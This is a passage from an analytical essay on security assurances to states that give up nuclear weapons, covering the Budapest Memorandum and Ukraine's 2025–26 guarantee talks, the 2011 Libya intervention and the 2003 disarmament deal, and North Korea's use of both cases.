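The United States and Britain met that expectation in some years but not in others. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union, which then included Britain, froze the assets of some Russian officials and businessmen, and that summer they restricted lending to Russian banks and oil companies. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions had initially reduced Russia's output by 1–1.5%. President Obama refused to send Ukraine lethal weapons, and the first American anti-tank missiles arrived in 2018. Britain began training Ukrainian soldiers in 2015 and sent about 2,000 anti-tank weapons in the weeks before the 2022 invasion.

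The response after the invasion was much larger, though the memorandum required none of it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research center, counted about €115 billion in American aid to Ukraine between January 2022 and June 2025, of which roughly €65 billion was military. Britain had committed £21.8 billion by the summer of 2025.

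Nearly all the American money dates from before January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2025 Trump stopped arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week to push Kyiv towards talks. This was not a breach either, because the United States had not promised that help, but it shows how little a country can rely on aid it has not been promised. From the summer of 2025 European governments paid for many of the American weapons that Ukraine received.

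American recognition of Russia's conquests would be harder to reconcile with the memorandum, because in paragraph 1 the United States undertook to respect Ukraine's existing borders. An American draft peace plan of November 2025 proposed treating Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian. Washington could reply that "de facto" only describes who is in control, or that Ukraine is free to agree to new borders. But formal recognition without Ukraine's consent would breach the memorandum on almost any reading.

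The Western response has been very valuable to Ukraine, which might not have survived without it. But it did almost nothing to deter the invasion, because Putin could not weigh a penalty that nobody had announced. In February 2022 he could see that the West had responded mildly to the seizure of Crimea. If the signatories had agreed in 1994 that an invasion would cost Russia its foreign reserves and bring Ukraine €65 billion in weapons, he would at least have had to consider this. He might still have invaded, since he seems to have expected to win within days.

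### Why the promise failed

Kuchma and Pifer both attribute the breach to the change from Yeltsin to Putin, which would make it a clear example of the type shift problem. In a 2026 statement for the memorandum's anniversary, Ukraine's foreign ministry said Kyiv had assumed in 1994 that agreements made at the highest level would not depend on shifting politics, according to Irta-fax's *Чому Будапештський меморандум став гірким уроком в історії України* (2026).

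But Putin did not take office determined to redraw the border. He signed a treaty confirming it in 2003, and in 2008 he told German television that Crimea was not disputed territory. In December 2009, when he was prime minister, Russia and the United States jointly confirmed that the 1994 assurances remained in force. So Ukraine had to worry that the same Russian leader would change his mind, as well as that a successor would think differently. Some people in Moscow had also wanted Crimea all along, including members of the parliament that claimed Sevastopol in 1993.

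The balance of power had also shifted in Russia's favour. Measured in dollars, Russia's economy grew more than tenfold between 1999 and 2013, mostly because of oil and gas. Ukraine's army had decayed so badly that in March 2014 the acting defence minister said only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready to fight. Seizing Crimea was therefore much easier than it would have been in the 1990s, when Russia was struggling to subdue Chechnya. Nuclear disarmament was only part of this shift, since the inherited warheads would have expired by 2014 and Ukraine had neglected its conventional forces for unrelated reasons.

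The memorandum's design made this worse, because the state most likely to attack Ukraine was one of the states making the promises. Russia's promise not to attack mattered most, since neither the United States nor Britain was ever going to invade, but it would no longer hold once Ukraine needed it. Russia could also block both of the procedures that were supposed to help, by vetoing action in the Security Council and by staying away from the consultations. A promise from the likely aggressor still has some use, because it records what counts as a violation and makes the aggressor's denials look worse. But the protection has to come from someone else, and no one provided it in 1994.

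### Ukraine's attempts at a better design

Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine sought stronger guarantees than it had received in 1994. At talks with Russia that moved to Istanbul in March, its negotiators offered permanent neutrality in return for guarantees from a group of states, including Russia, that would have to help Ukraine if it were attacked. Drafts that *The New York Times* published in 2024 show that Russian negotiators then added a clause requiring all the guarantors to agree before any could act. The clause would have let Russia veto help for Ukraine, as it could under the Budapest Memorandum, and was one of several reasons the talks failed.

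Ukraine's next security agreements did not include Russia. In January 2024 Britain signed a ten-year security agreement with Ukraine, and by the end of the year more than two dozen other governments had done the same. Under the British agreement, if Russia attacks again, the two countries must consult within 24 hours at the request of either. Britain also commits to providing "swift and sustained" military help and economic aid, and to imposing costs on Russia. The American agreement, which President Biden signed in June 2024, also calls for consultations within 24 hours, but only "if possible".

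These agreements fix some of the faults of the Budapest Memorandum. They set a deadline and roughly describe the help to be given, and Russia cannot block them. They still don't oblige anyone to fight, so they are positive assurances rather than security guarantees. The American agreement is also easy to leave, because Biden did not submit it to the Senate and either side can end it with six months' notice. It therefore gives Ukraine little protection against a political shift in Washington.

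Since August 2025 negotiators have been discussing a stronger commitment to Ukraine's security. After Putin and Trump met in Alaska that month, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said Russia had conceded that the United States could offer Ukraine "Article 5-like protection", according to Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026). More than a year later the parties had still not agreed on what the phrase meant.

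NATO's Article 5 requires every member to assist an ally under attack, but each member decides what help is necessary and whether to use force. Zadorozhnyy explains in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) that an "Article 5-like" promise is even less specific, because it does not establish who would respond to an attack or what they would do. In Dunina's *Мир без гарантий или гарантии без мира* (2026), Ukrainian analysts warn that such a promise could turn into another Budapest Memorandum, and they expect the Americans to interpret it as a duty to discuss whether to intervene.

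Taken literally, that criticism also applies to NATO. Article 5 is believable mostly because of things outside its text, such as American troops stationed in Europe, a joint command, shared war plans and decades of exercises. Zelensky seems to have this in mind when he says that Article 5 means having partner forces on your territory. An attack on a country with American soldiers in it would probably kill some of them, and an American president would find it very hard to do nothing. Troops are also expensive to send and visible when they leave, so they are better evidence of commitment than words. Euronews' *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026) reports that Zelensky has asked Washington and the Europeans to spell out how they would respond to a new attack. Kuchma, who in 1994 accepted a consultation clause with no deadline, also wants any new guarantee to set out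 precise procedures.

### The negotiations in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 Witkoff and another of Trump's envoys, his son-in-law Jared Kushner, met Zelensky and European leaders in Berlin. Kushner said that the Americans had got the Russians "comfortable" with a guarantee based on Article 5. Putin, who was meeting Trump and Xi Jinping in China the same day, repeated that foreign troops in Ukraine were unacceptable. The two statements are compatible if the guarantee that Russia accepts excludes foreign troops.

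American negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops to Ukraine or setting up bases there, Zadorozhnyy reports, and Zelensky has told allies that he does not understand what an American commitment would mean without them. A coalition led by France, Germany and Britain has considered sending its own force after a ceasefire, but the Kremlin rejects this too. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 29 November that such a deployment was "the very reason" Russia had launched the war (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says European Push To Deploy Troops to Ukraine Is Hindering Peace Efforts*). In early 2022, before the war began, no European government had a plan to station a post-ceasefire force in Ukraine, so he can only have meant a Western military presence in general.

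Russia's objection to foreign troops in Ukraine is hard to negotiate away. A Russian government that wants to keep the option of attacking again will object to any guarantee that would prevent an attack. Great powers often dislike foreign forces near their borders, so Russia might object even if it plans no further war. But Ukraine has no way to tell which motive is behind the objection, and it has already relied once on Russia's good intentions.

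The United States has changed its position on one point since 1994, when it wanted to avoid a Senate vote. According to Zoria (2026), in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, Kushner said that any guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used. A vote would not completely bind a future president, but it would make the promise harder to abandon than Biden's agreement. This matters to Zelensky, who said in November that the guarantees must last well beyond Trump's time in office, "preferably forever, or at least for decades".

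The two governments also disagree about timing. Zelensky wants the commitments in writing now, while Washington wants to include them in the final peace settlement. If Ukraine made territorial concessions first, it would have less to bargain with when the details of the guarantee were negotiated, as Libya did after shipping out its centrifuges. The Americans worry that an early guarantee would give Kyiv less reason to settle.

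Time pressure may be making this harder. According to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026), Washington has urged Kyiv to reach a deal by January 2027 because it expects the new Congress to be more supportive of Ukraine. If so, Ukraine has a reason to wait, since that Congress would probably vote on the guarantee.

There was some progress on 30 November. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands both NATO's forces and American forces in Europe, went to Kyiv with concrete options that Zelensky said the Americans and Europeans had jointly confirmed. Davyd Arakhamia, one of Ukraine's negotiators, said it was now "much clearer" what the guarantees would look like, according to *Ukraine's Zelensky Discusses Security Guarantees With Top Nato Commander* (2026), a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu. Neither said publicly what the options were, so it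 is unclear whether the Americans had changed their minds about troops.

Russia has not accepted any of this, and the parties do not yet agree on who should take part in the talks. *Kremlin Aide Denies Russia Agreed to Include Europe in Ukraine Peace Talks* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that American envoys said in mid-November that Russia would let European representatives join the next round, but a Kremlin aide denied it. On 4 December, American, Ukrainian and European officials reviewed the guarantees again and declared themselves "fully prepared" for talks. Their *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on Russia to agree on a date. The next day, the 32nd anniversary of the signing in Budapest, Russia fired ballistic missiles at Kyiv.

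## The 2011 intervention in Libya and whether it broke a promise

Russia broke written commitments in the Budapest Memorandum. It is harder to say whether the United States and Britain broke a promise to Libya in 2011, because they had put so little of what they promised in writing.

### From protest to air war

Protests began in Benghazi, Libya's second-largest city, in mid-February 2011, soon after crowds had forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Security forces shot at the demonstrators, some army units changed sides, and by the end of the month rebels held most of eastern Libya. On 26 February the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Qaddafi and several of his children, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court.

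At about this time Tony Blair telephoned Qaddafi two or three times and told him to stop the violence and leave the country. As prime minister in 2003, Blair had told Qaddafi that Britain and the United States would respond well if he disarmed. Blair described the 2011 calls in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). He said he was acting as a private citizen, though he had cleared the calls with Washington and spoken to London. As Blair remembered it, the gist of Qaddafi's reply was "But if I do that, what will they do?" Blair could not tell him, because neither government had committed itself to anything.

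By mid-March Qaddafi's army had recovered and was closing in on Benghazi, and he had threatened to show "no mercy" there. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. French aircraft attacked two days later, and British and American cruise missiles followed that evening. NATO took command at the end of the month.

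Tripoli fell to the rebels in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy leaving Sirte, Qaddafi's last stronghold. He was in it, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

### How protecting civilians became removing Qaddafi

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011) gives the full text of the resolution. In paragraph 4 the Council allowed member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but ruled out any occupation force. It also demanded a ceasefire, backed mediation by the UN and the African Union, and reaffirmed its commitment to Libya's sovereignty. The resolution did not mention removing Qaddafi or define when the threat to civilians would be over. Russia's ambassador complained before the operation began that nobody had explained its limits.

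The coalition's leaders at first described the limits quite strictly. On 18 March Obama, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, gave Qaddafi a list of conditions that he could have met while staying in office. He had to cease fire, halt his advance on Benghazi, pull back from three other towns, restore their water and power, and let in aid. In *PM statement to the House on Libya*, on 21 March, Cameron said Qaddafi had announced a ceasefire but kept his tanks moving. Cameron told MPs that the resolution gave no legal authority to remove Qaddafi by military means, then added that Libya had "no decent future" with him in power.

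A week later, in *President Obama's Speech on Libya* (2011), Obama made the same distinction. He wanted Qaddafi gone and would work towards that without using force. He said that making Qaddafi's removal a military aim "would be a mistake" because it would split the coalition and might require ground troops. He added that regime change in Iraq had taken eight years and cost nearly a trillion dollars.

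The coalition did not keep to this position for long. On 10 April Qaddafi accepted an African Union plan for a ceasefire and talks, but the rebels rejected it the next day because it did not require him to leave power. On 14 April Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy (2011), in *Libya's Pathway to Peace*, repeated that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but also wrote that "so long as Qaddafi is in power, NATO must maintain its operations". Together, these statements meant that the bombing would continue until he left power, whether or not he met the conditions of 18 March. In Pauly's terms, the threat had stopped being conditional, so Qaddafi had little reason to comply, though he might well have broken another ceasefire anyway.

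The coalition also helped the rebels fight. France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains that summer. It relied on paragraph 4, in which the Council had authorised measures to protect civilians "notwithstanding" the arms embargo.

The cross-party Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in September 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change. It also said that the government had "failed to identify that the threat to civilians was overstated", according to MaltaToday's *UK MPs place blame on Cameron's Libya intervention for country’s ‘collapse’*. Qaddafi's forces had retaken other towns without a large massacre, and when he threatened Benghazi in a broadcast, he also offered to spare rebels who laid down their arms. The Foreign Office replied that the Arab League had called for action and the Security Council had authorised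 it. That explains why the intervention began, but not why it continued until Qaddafi fell.

The committee judged the danger to Benghazi with five years' hindsight, but Cameron had only a few days to assess it. Qaddafi's forces had killed demonstrators and were shelling Misrata, and he had a long record of political killings. The committee's finding that the mission drifted from protecting civilians to regime change is better supported than its finding about Benghazi, because the leaders' own statements show the shift within a month of the intervention's start.

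Some officials had looked for a point at which the campaign could stop. Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces in 2011, told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build in something that would let politics reassert itself. Blair did not think that the coalition had exceeded the resolution. He said that once a coalition uses force to protect people from a regime, the line between that and removing the regime becomes "pretty thin". When Qaddafi's forces were shelling Misrata, destroying their artillery both protected civilians and helped the rebels win. By October, however, the rebels were besieging a city and NATO was still bombing Qaddafi's forces inside it, so it is hard to accept that the coalition stayed within the resolution, at least in the final months.

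### The argument over breach

If NATO went further than the Security Council allowed, it wronged the Council's other members, who had voted or abstained on the basis of the resolution's text. That would not by itself mean that anyone broke a promise made to Qaddafi in 2003.

No published account of the 2003 talks includes a promise that Qaddafi's government would survive. Libya asked for a guarantee and was refused. The bargain concerned weapons, and the Americans and British did stop punishing Libya for those. They attacked in 2011 because of how Qaddafi was responding to a revolt that Libyans had started. The record of the years in between does not suggest that they were waiting for a chance to remove him. A diplomat had told the chairman of the British inquiry that British strategy amounted to "betting the shop on Saif", the Qaddafi son who was expected to reform the country. France, which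 flew the first strikes, had taken no part in the 2003 talks.

Those who see a betrayal reply that the deal did not need to state that the regime would survive, because every reward Qaddafi received, from oil investment to embassies, was worth something to him only while he remained in power. On this view, a government that asks a dictator to disarm and then restores relations with him has accepted him as the ruler of his country. Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, groups Libya with Ukraine and Iran's 2015 nuclear deal as bargains that ended in betrayal.

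There is some evidence that the Libyans understood the deal this way. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament*, a monograph from the US Marine Corps University (Cigar 2012), reports that soon after the 2003 announcement Saif al-Islam told a Saudi-owned newspaper that the United States "has committed itself to defend us". That cannot have been accurate, and Saif had to justify a controversial decision to Arab readers. But his father still seemed to think in 2011 that he was owed something. During the bombing he wrote to the European Parliament and the US Congress, asked for it to end, and reminded them that Libya had cancelled its nuclear programme voluntarily.

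A remark by Saif, reported in the Wilson Center article, supports both sides. About five years before the 2011 uprising, he said that his father had feared a Western-backed uprising before agreeing to disarm, so the remark was not hindsight. It shows that survival was central to the bargain for Qaddafi, but also that he foresaw this particular danger, failed to get a promise about it, and went ahead anyway. Because he knowingly accepted the risk, his complaint is weaker, though he may have been encouraged to think the risk was small.

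Qaddafi got more of value than acceptance of his regime. He had more than seven years of higher oil income and normal diplomacy, which were worth something to a ruler in his sixties. Before 2011, when nobody was threatening to overthrow him, Libya's complaints were mostly about other things. In November 2009 Qaddafi held up a shipment of enriched uranium, almost the last leverage he had, and his son Saif explained that Libya wanted military equipment, more "respect" and a faster end to American trade restrictions.

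Britain's conduct is harder to defend than that of the United States, because of the joint letter it signed in 2006. It had promised not to use force against Libya's political independence or interfere in its internal affairs, and in 2011 it did both. Its defence is that members' obligations under the UN Charter override their other agreements, and lawyers generally take this to cover force that the Security Council has authorised. That defence applies to the strikes that stayed within Resolution 1973. To the extent that Britain went beyond the resolution to remove Qaddafi, the defence does not apply, and Britain broke the letter as well. Britain could answer that it had made its promise to Libya, not to Qaddafi, and that in July 2011 it had recognised the rebels' council as Libya's government. But a promise of non-interference gives little protection if the country that made it can choose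 which side in a civil war it applies to.

So the United States broke no known promise, and Britain probably broke one, at least in the later part of the war. Both disappointed an expectation they had encouraged. Blair came close to admitting this when he told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that he had wanted Qaddafi to leave by agreement, partly in recognition of his years of co-operation. He still thought Qaddafi had to go, because "you can't justify the maintenance of the regime" once its people have risen up.

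### If Libya had kept its weapons

Qaddafi's circle was certain that disarmament had left Libya open to attack. Cigar quotes someone whom a Russian reporter described as being as close as possible to Qaddafi: "If there were an atom bomb, no one would be attacking us." That is probably true of a finished bomb, but the programme had gone so badly that Libya was very unlikely to have had one by 2011, even if the work had continued. Libya would also have had to continue without its main supplier, Khan's network, which American and British intelligence had already infiltrated.

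A half-built nuclear programme might have made things worse by giving foreign governments a reason to send in troops. They would have had to worry about who would get the uranium and centrifuges if Qaddafi lost control of the country.

Libya's chemical weapons were real, and the 2011 war offers some evidence of whether they could deter an attack. Qaddafi still had part of the arsenal, both declared stocks and hidden munitions filled with mustard agent. They did not stop the air strikes, and he did not use them. The test is imperfect, because the hidden munitions could not deter anyone who did not know about them, and Libya had destroyed the empty bombs it would have needed for its declared agent. But mustard agent is little use against aircraft, and an American-led coalition attacked Iraq in 1991 even though Iraq had a much larger chemical arsenal and missiles to carry it.

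The Scud C missiles might have mattered more. Libya fired two older Scuds at the Italian island of Lampedusa after the American air raid of 1986, and both missed. With the longer-range missiles it gave up in 2004, it could have threatened Malta and perhaps the bases in Sicily that NATO aircraft were using. Italy was a reluctant member of the coalition, and a chemical threat to its territory might have kept it out. The same threat might equally have led the coalition to destroy the missiles on the first night. Coalition forces largely disabled Libya's air defences within two days, so Qaddafi would probably have gained more from modern anti-aircraft missiles than from anything he surrendered.

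Blair thought the bigger danger from Libya's chemical weapons in 2011 would have been extremist groups getting hold of them after the state collapsed. That is a good argument that the 2003 deal was worthwhile for everyone else, but it doesn't show that the deal was worthwhile for Qaddafi.

Libya might also have been attacked sooner if it had not disarmed. Bush had reportedly threatened an attack in 2001, and after the seizure of the centrifuge parts in 2003 he would have had far better evidence against Libya than he had against Iraq. An invasion seems unlikely because the US army was busy in Iraq, but he could have destroyed a few buildings full of centrifuges without one. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor from the air in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. After a similar strike on Libya, Qaddafi would have lost the programme without getting anything in return, and would have faced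 the 2011 uprising poorer and under sanctions.

Disarmament therefore probably did little to decide Qaddafi's fate. He gave up the chance that Libya would eventually build a bomb if his government lasted long enough, and judging by Libya's first three decades of trying, that chance was small.

### Promising safety to a government that attacks its people

A promise not to invade a country is fairly simple when the danger comes from abroad. But the worst danger to Qaddafi, as to most dictators, came from his own people. To protect him from that, the United States and Britain would have had to promise to stay out whatever he did to Libyans.

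They could hardly have made that promise, and Qaddafi would have been unwise to believe it. Elected leaders come under the most pressure to intervene when a government is shooting demonstrators or shelling towns, just when that government most needs them to stay out. Obama said in his speech on Libya that he had refused to wait for images of mass graves before acting. Another president might have waited, but nobody in 2003 could have known who would be president or how bad the violence would be. A believable promise would also have been harmful, because Qaddafi could have killed protesters without fearing foreign intervention.

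The alternative is to make an exception for atrocities. In 2005 the UN's members, including Libya, agreed that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from crimes such as genocide and ethnic cleansing, and that the Security Council may act when a government manifestly fails to do so. Any assurance given since then arguably contains this exception, even if unwritten. A democracy that doesn't intend to commit such crimes loses nothing through the exception, but a dictator loses most of the protection he was promised.

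In the earlier model, a leader who expected to die if betrayed could tolerate a risk of at most 2%. Suppose he sees a one in five chance of a serious revolt over the next twenty years, and an even chance that foreign powers would then join in against him if he had disarmed. That is a 10% risk from this source alone, even if the governments making the promise are entirely sincere. It counts against disarming only if the weapon would have kept those powers out. Libya's almost certainly would not have, but a ruler with a working bomb could reasonably think that his would.

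Outside powers could narrow the exception without giving it up. They could promise that any intervention would be limited to stopping attacks on civilians and would end when the attacks ended. The coalition offered roughly this on 18 March 2011 but had dropped it by the middle of April. They could also offer a ruler a safe way out. Blair had something like this in mind when he told Qaddafi to go somewhere safe if he could, but the Security Council referred Libya to the International Criminal Court the next day, and a leader facing prosecution has few safe places to go. Both ideas depend on governments restraining themselves in a war they are winning against a man they despise, and the next ruler asked to disarm will know that they did not do so in Libya.

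## How North Korea reads the two cases

On 22 March 2011, three days after the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 disarmament deal as the first step in the attack. It accused the United States of coaxing Libya to disarm with sweet words such as "guarantee of security" and then swallowing the country up by force. It concluded that North Korea had been right to put its army first. *Libya's Lessons for North Korea* (Lewis, 2011) reproduces the ministry's English text.

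A State Department spokesman, Mark Toner, replied the same day that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its decision to disarm (Hwang 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*). His reply fairly explained why the coalition attacked, but it did not address North Korea's other claim, that disarmament had made Libya easier to attack. North Korea was wrong about the promise of security, since the United States had refused Libya's request for a guarantee in 2003. Choquette (2018), in *The Wrong Model*, adds that there is no evidence that the deal and the later war were part of one plan.

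KCNA, the state news agency, twice repeated the argument just after a nuclear test. In February 2013, a week after the third test, it wrote of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes halfway (Transcend Media Service, *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*). In January 2016, two days after the fourth test, it said Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi had met destruction after losing the foundations of their nuclear programmes and giving them up "of their own accord" (Inquirer, *N. Korea cites Kadhafi's 'destruction' in nuke test defense*).

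The comparison is loose. UN inspectors dismantled Saddam's programme after he lost a war, so he did not give it up voluntarily. Neither he nor Qaddafi ever had a nuclear weapon, while North Korea had tested four devices by then.

### Three meanings of the "Libya model"

In the spring of 2018, as Trump and Kim Jong Un prepared to meet in Singapore, John Bolton became Trump's national security adviser. Bolton's colleagues had kept him out of the Libyan talks in 2003, but on 29 April 2018 he said in a television interview that he had the Libya model of 2003 and 2004 very much in mind for North Korea. He meant that Kim should disclose his whole weapons programme, ship it out of the country quickly and be rewarded afterwards.

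Kim Kye Gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, replied on 16 May by threatening to reconsider the summit. He said it was absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with Libya, which had been at an early stage of nuclear development. Choquette draws the same distinction in arguing against the Americans, and it is hard to reconcile with KCNA's use of Libya as a warning.

The next day Trump said that the Libyan model was not what he had in mind for North Korea at all. But he was thinking of the 2011 war, which he called a "total decimation", and not of the model Bolton had proposed. He said the same thing would most likely happen to North Korea if there was no deal, and that Kim would stay in power with very strong protections if there was one.

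On 21 May Vice President Mike Pence used the phrase as an explicit threat, saying that things would end as they had in Libya if Kim did not make a deal. On 24 May another North Korean diplomat, Choe Son Hui, called Pence a "political dummy" and said her country had made great sacrifices to avoid Libya's path. Trump cancelled the summit that day, then revived it a week later.

Trump and Pence had the order of events backwards. Qaddafi died after making a deal, so his fate is a poor way to frighten someone into making one. Schelling's point about threats applies because their example was a ruler who had complied. Bolton's version at least described a bargain, but under it Kim would have to hand over finished weapons before he received anything, whereas Libya had handed over only parts. Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, had already described the lesson of Libya much as the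 North Koreans did. Choquette quotes him as saying that states with nuclear weapons should never give them up and that states without them should get them.

### Kim's position in 2025 and 2026

Kim was still using the argument in September 2025, when he told North Korea's parliament that the world already knew what the United States did after forcing other countries to disarm (Michigan Public, 2025). In the same speech he said he had good memories of Trump and would talk if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearisation. At a party congress in February 2026 he again made talks conditional on American recognition of North Korea as a nuclear-armed state (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*).

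Kim took a firmer position in a speech to parliament in March 2026. He called North Korea's nuclear status "absolutely irreversible" and accused the United States of state terrorism, an apparent reference to the war on Iran (Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status*). He also refused to exchange disarmament for economic benefits or security guarantees, according to Aaj TV's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea’s nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*. He said world events had shown what truly guaranteed a state's existence. Kim was thus refusing to disarm in return for a promise of non-aggression, which his father's government had demanded from Washington in 2002.

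North Korea's constitution commits the state to keep developing nuclear weapons, so even talks about a pause would contradict it, as the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, points out in *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). This only weakly constrains Kim, since his parliament approves whatever he wants and revised the constitution again in March 2026. But the public commitment would make a reversal more embarrassing.

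In November 2026 Trump offered to meet Kim during a trip to Asia, and Kim ignored him. On 25 November Kim toured two factories that make nuclear material, one of them newly opened, and called for more weapons, according to the Associated Press' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). This time he accused Washington of encouraging its allies in the region to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and of promising to share its nuclear weapons with them (Euronews' *North Korea’s Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026)), a complaint unrelated to Libya.

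Earlier that month, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had said that Kim Jong Un wanted nuclear weapons to keep his regime alive and not to expand its territory, the journalist Jooheon Kim (2026) reports in *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival*. If Rubio is right, a security assurance would address Kim Jong Un's actual fear, but the United States has already given North Korea three.

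### The assurances North Korea received

The first came in the Agreed Framework of October 1994, six weeks before the signing in Budapest. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return, the United States would supply fuel oil, arrange for two nuclear power reactors by 2003, and provide "formal assurances" against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. The framework committed the United States to give these assurances but did not itself give them. In October 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other, but fifteen months later President George W. Bush included North Korea in his "axis of evil".

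In an October 2002 statement that Hayes and Bruce (2011) reprint in *Supporting Online Material*, North Korea's foreign ministry complained that after eight years the builders had only prepared the reactor site, that American sanctions continued, and that Washington had made North Korea a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. The last complaint had some basis, because a leaked Pentagon review from that year had named North Korea among the countries against which the United States might need nuclear weapons. But the ministry also claimed falsely that the Americans had kept none of their commitments, when they had been delivering the fuel oil. American officials had just accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the country had in fact bought centrifuge technology from Khan, Libya's supplier. By January 2003 the fuel shipments had stopped and North Korea had announced that it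 was leaving the NPT.

The second assurance was broader. In September 2005, at talks in Beijing with China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, the United States stated that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes. Four days earlier, however, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million in North Korean funds. North Korea refused to return to the talks until it got the money back, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device.

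Pauly's warning about coercers with several complaints fits this episode well. The diplomats were offering to reward concessions on weapons while other American officials were punishing North Korea over financial crime. The two sides repaired the deal in 2007, and North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon the next year. But the two sides then quarrelled over how to verify North Korea's declarations. North Korea left the talks in April 2009 and carried out another nuclear test in May.

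Trump gave the third assurance in Singapore on 12 June 2018, when he committed to provide "security guarantees" and Kim committed to the "complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula". They defined neither phrase. Nobody was offering to defend North Korea, so the American promise was at most a negative assurance. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea, which was of some value to Kim. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon in return for an end to the main UN sanctions. Trump wanted much more. He reportedly handed Kim a paper that followed Bolton's Libya model, asking him to send his warheads and bomb fuel to the United States, and the talks failed.

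The United States has not attacked North Korea, so it has not broken its word as Russia did with Ukraine. Whether it kept its 1994 commitment is less clear, because that commitment covered threats as well as use. In all three cases the wider bargain collapsed, and North Korea did at least as much to cause that as the United States did. Still, even without knowing anything about Libya, a North Korean official in 2010 had good reason to think that American assurances did not last from one president to the next.

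### Silence about the Budapest Memorandum

North Korea does not appear to have cited the Budapest Memorandum in public, although Ukraine should be a better example for it than Libya. Ukraine surrendered actual warheads, got written assurances from a great power, and then lost territory to that power. Mostly outsiders make the comparison, such as Lee Yang-goo, a former South Korean ambassador to Kyiv. He told NK News that Pyongyang would probably expect any disarmament deal with the West to fail as the memorandum did.

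The likely reason for the silence is North Korea's alliance with Russia. The two countries signed a defence treaty in 2024, and North Korea has sent thousands of troops to help in the war. It could hardly cite the memorandum as a warning without saying that Russia broke it. Officially, it has blamed the United States. In February 2022 the foreign ministry's website carried an article attributing the crisis in Ukraine to American high-handedness. The database of the party newspaper, *Rodong Sinmun*, also lists the article, but the printed edition left it out, according to *Quick Take* (2024) from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea.

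In April 2023 Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and one of his main spokespeople, attacked Ukraine for wanting nuclear weapons. Her evidence included an online petition with fewer than 1,000 signatures, according to Reuters' *North Korea accuses Ukraine of having nuclear ambitions* (2023). She suggested Zelensky's office might be behind the petition but offered no proof. She also said Zelensky had announced in his Munich speech that he intended to make Ukraine a nuclear state again. She said Ukraine's "nuclear daydream" would make it a clearer target for Russia's weapons.

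In his Munich speech, days before the invasion, Zelensky appealed for help under the Budapest Memorandum. Kim Yo Jong seems to have picked out his doubts about the decisions of 1994 and left out the broken promise that prompted them. *Sister of North's leader blasts Ukraine over nukes*, the newspaper report of her statement on Daum News, added the background about the memorandum.

North Korea defends its own weapons by arguing that a state without them is helpless, yet it condemns Ukraine, which was invaded, for drawing the same conclusion. That suggests it chooses its public examples by which governments they make look bad. Its statements don't show what Kim believes privately, and he may well have taken the same lesson from Ukraine and decided not to mention it to Putin.

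### Cause or justification

North Korea built the bomb before the 2011 intervention in Libya, so the intervention cannot be the reason. Its foreign ministry claimed a right to nuclear weapons in October 2002, and the country carried out its first two tests in 2006 and 2009. In November 2010, four months before the bombing of Libya began, North Korea also showed visiting American scholars a uranium enrichment plant.

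North Korea was arguing that disarmament invites attack before the Libyan war. In April 2003, as American troops closed in on Baghdad, its foreign ministry said that disarming through inspections "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it", and that even a non-aggression treaty with Washington would not prevent one (Mail & Guardian's *North Korea to put faith in deterrence* (2003)). Three weeks later North Korea was again asking for such a treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea, U.S. Meet; Pyongyang Said to Claim Nukes* records, and in 2005 it promised to disarm. It kept negotiating even though the ministry had stated the lesson of Iraq as firmly as it later stated the lesson of Libya.

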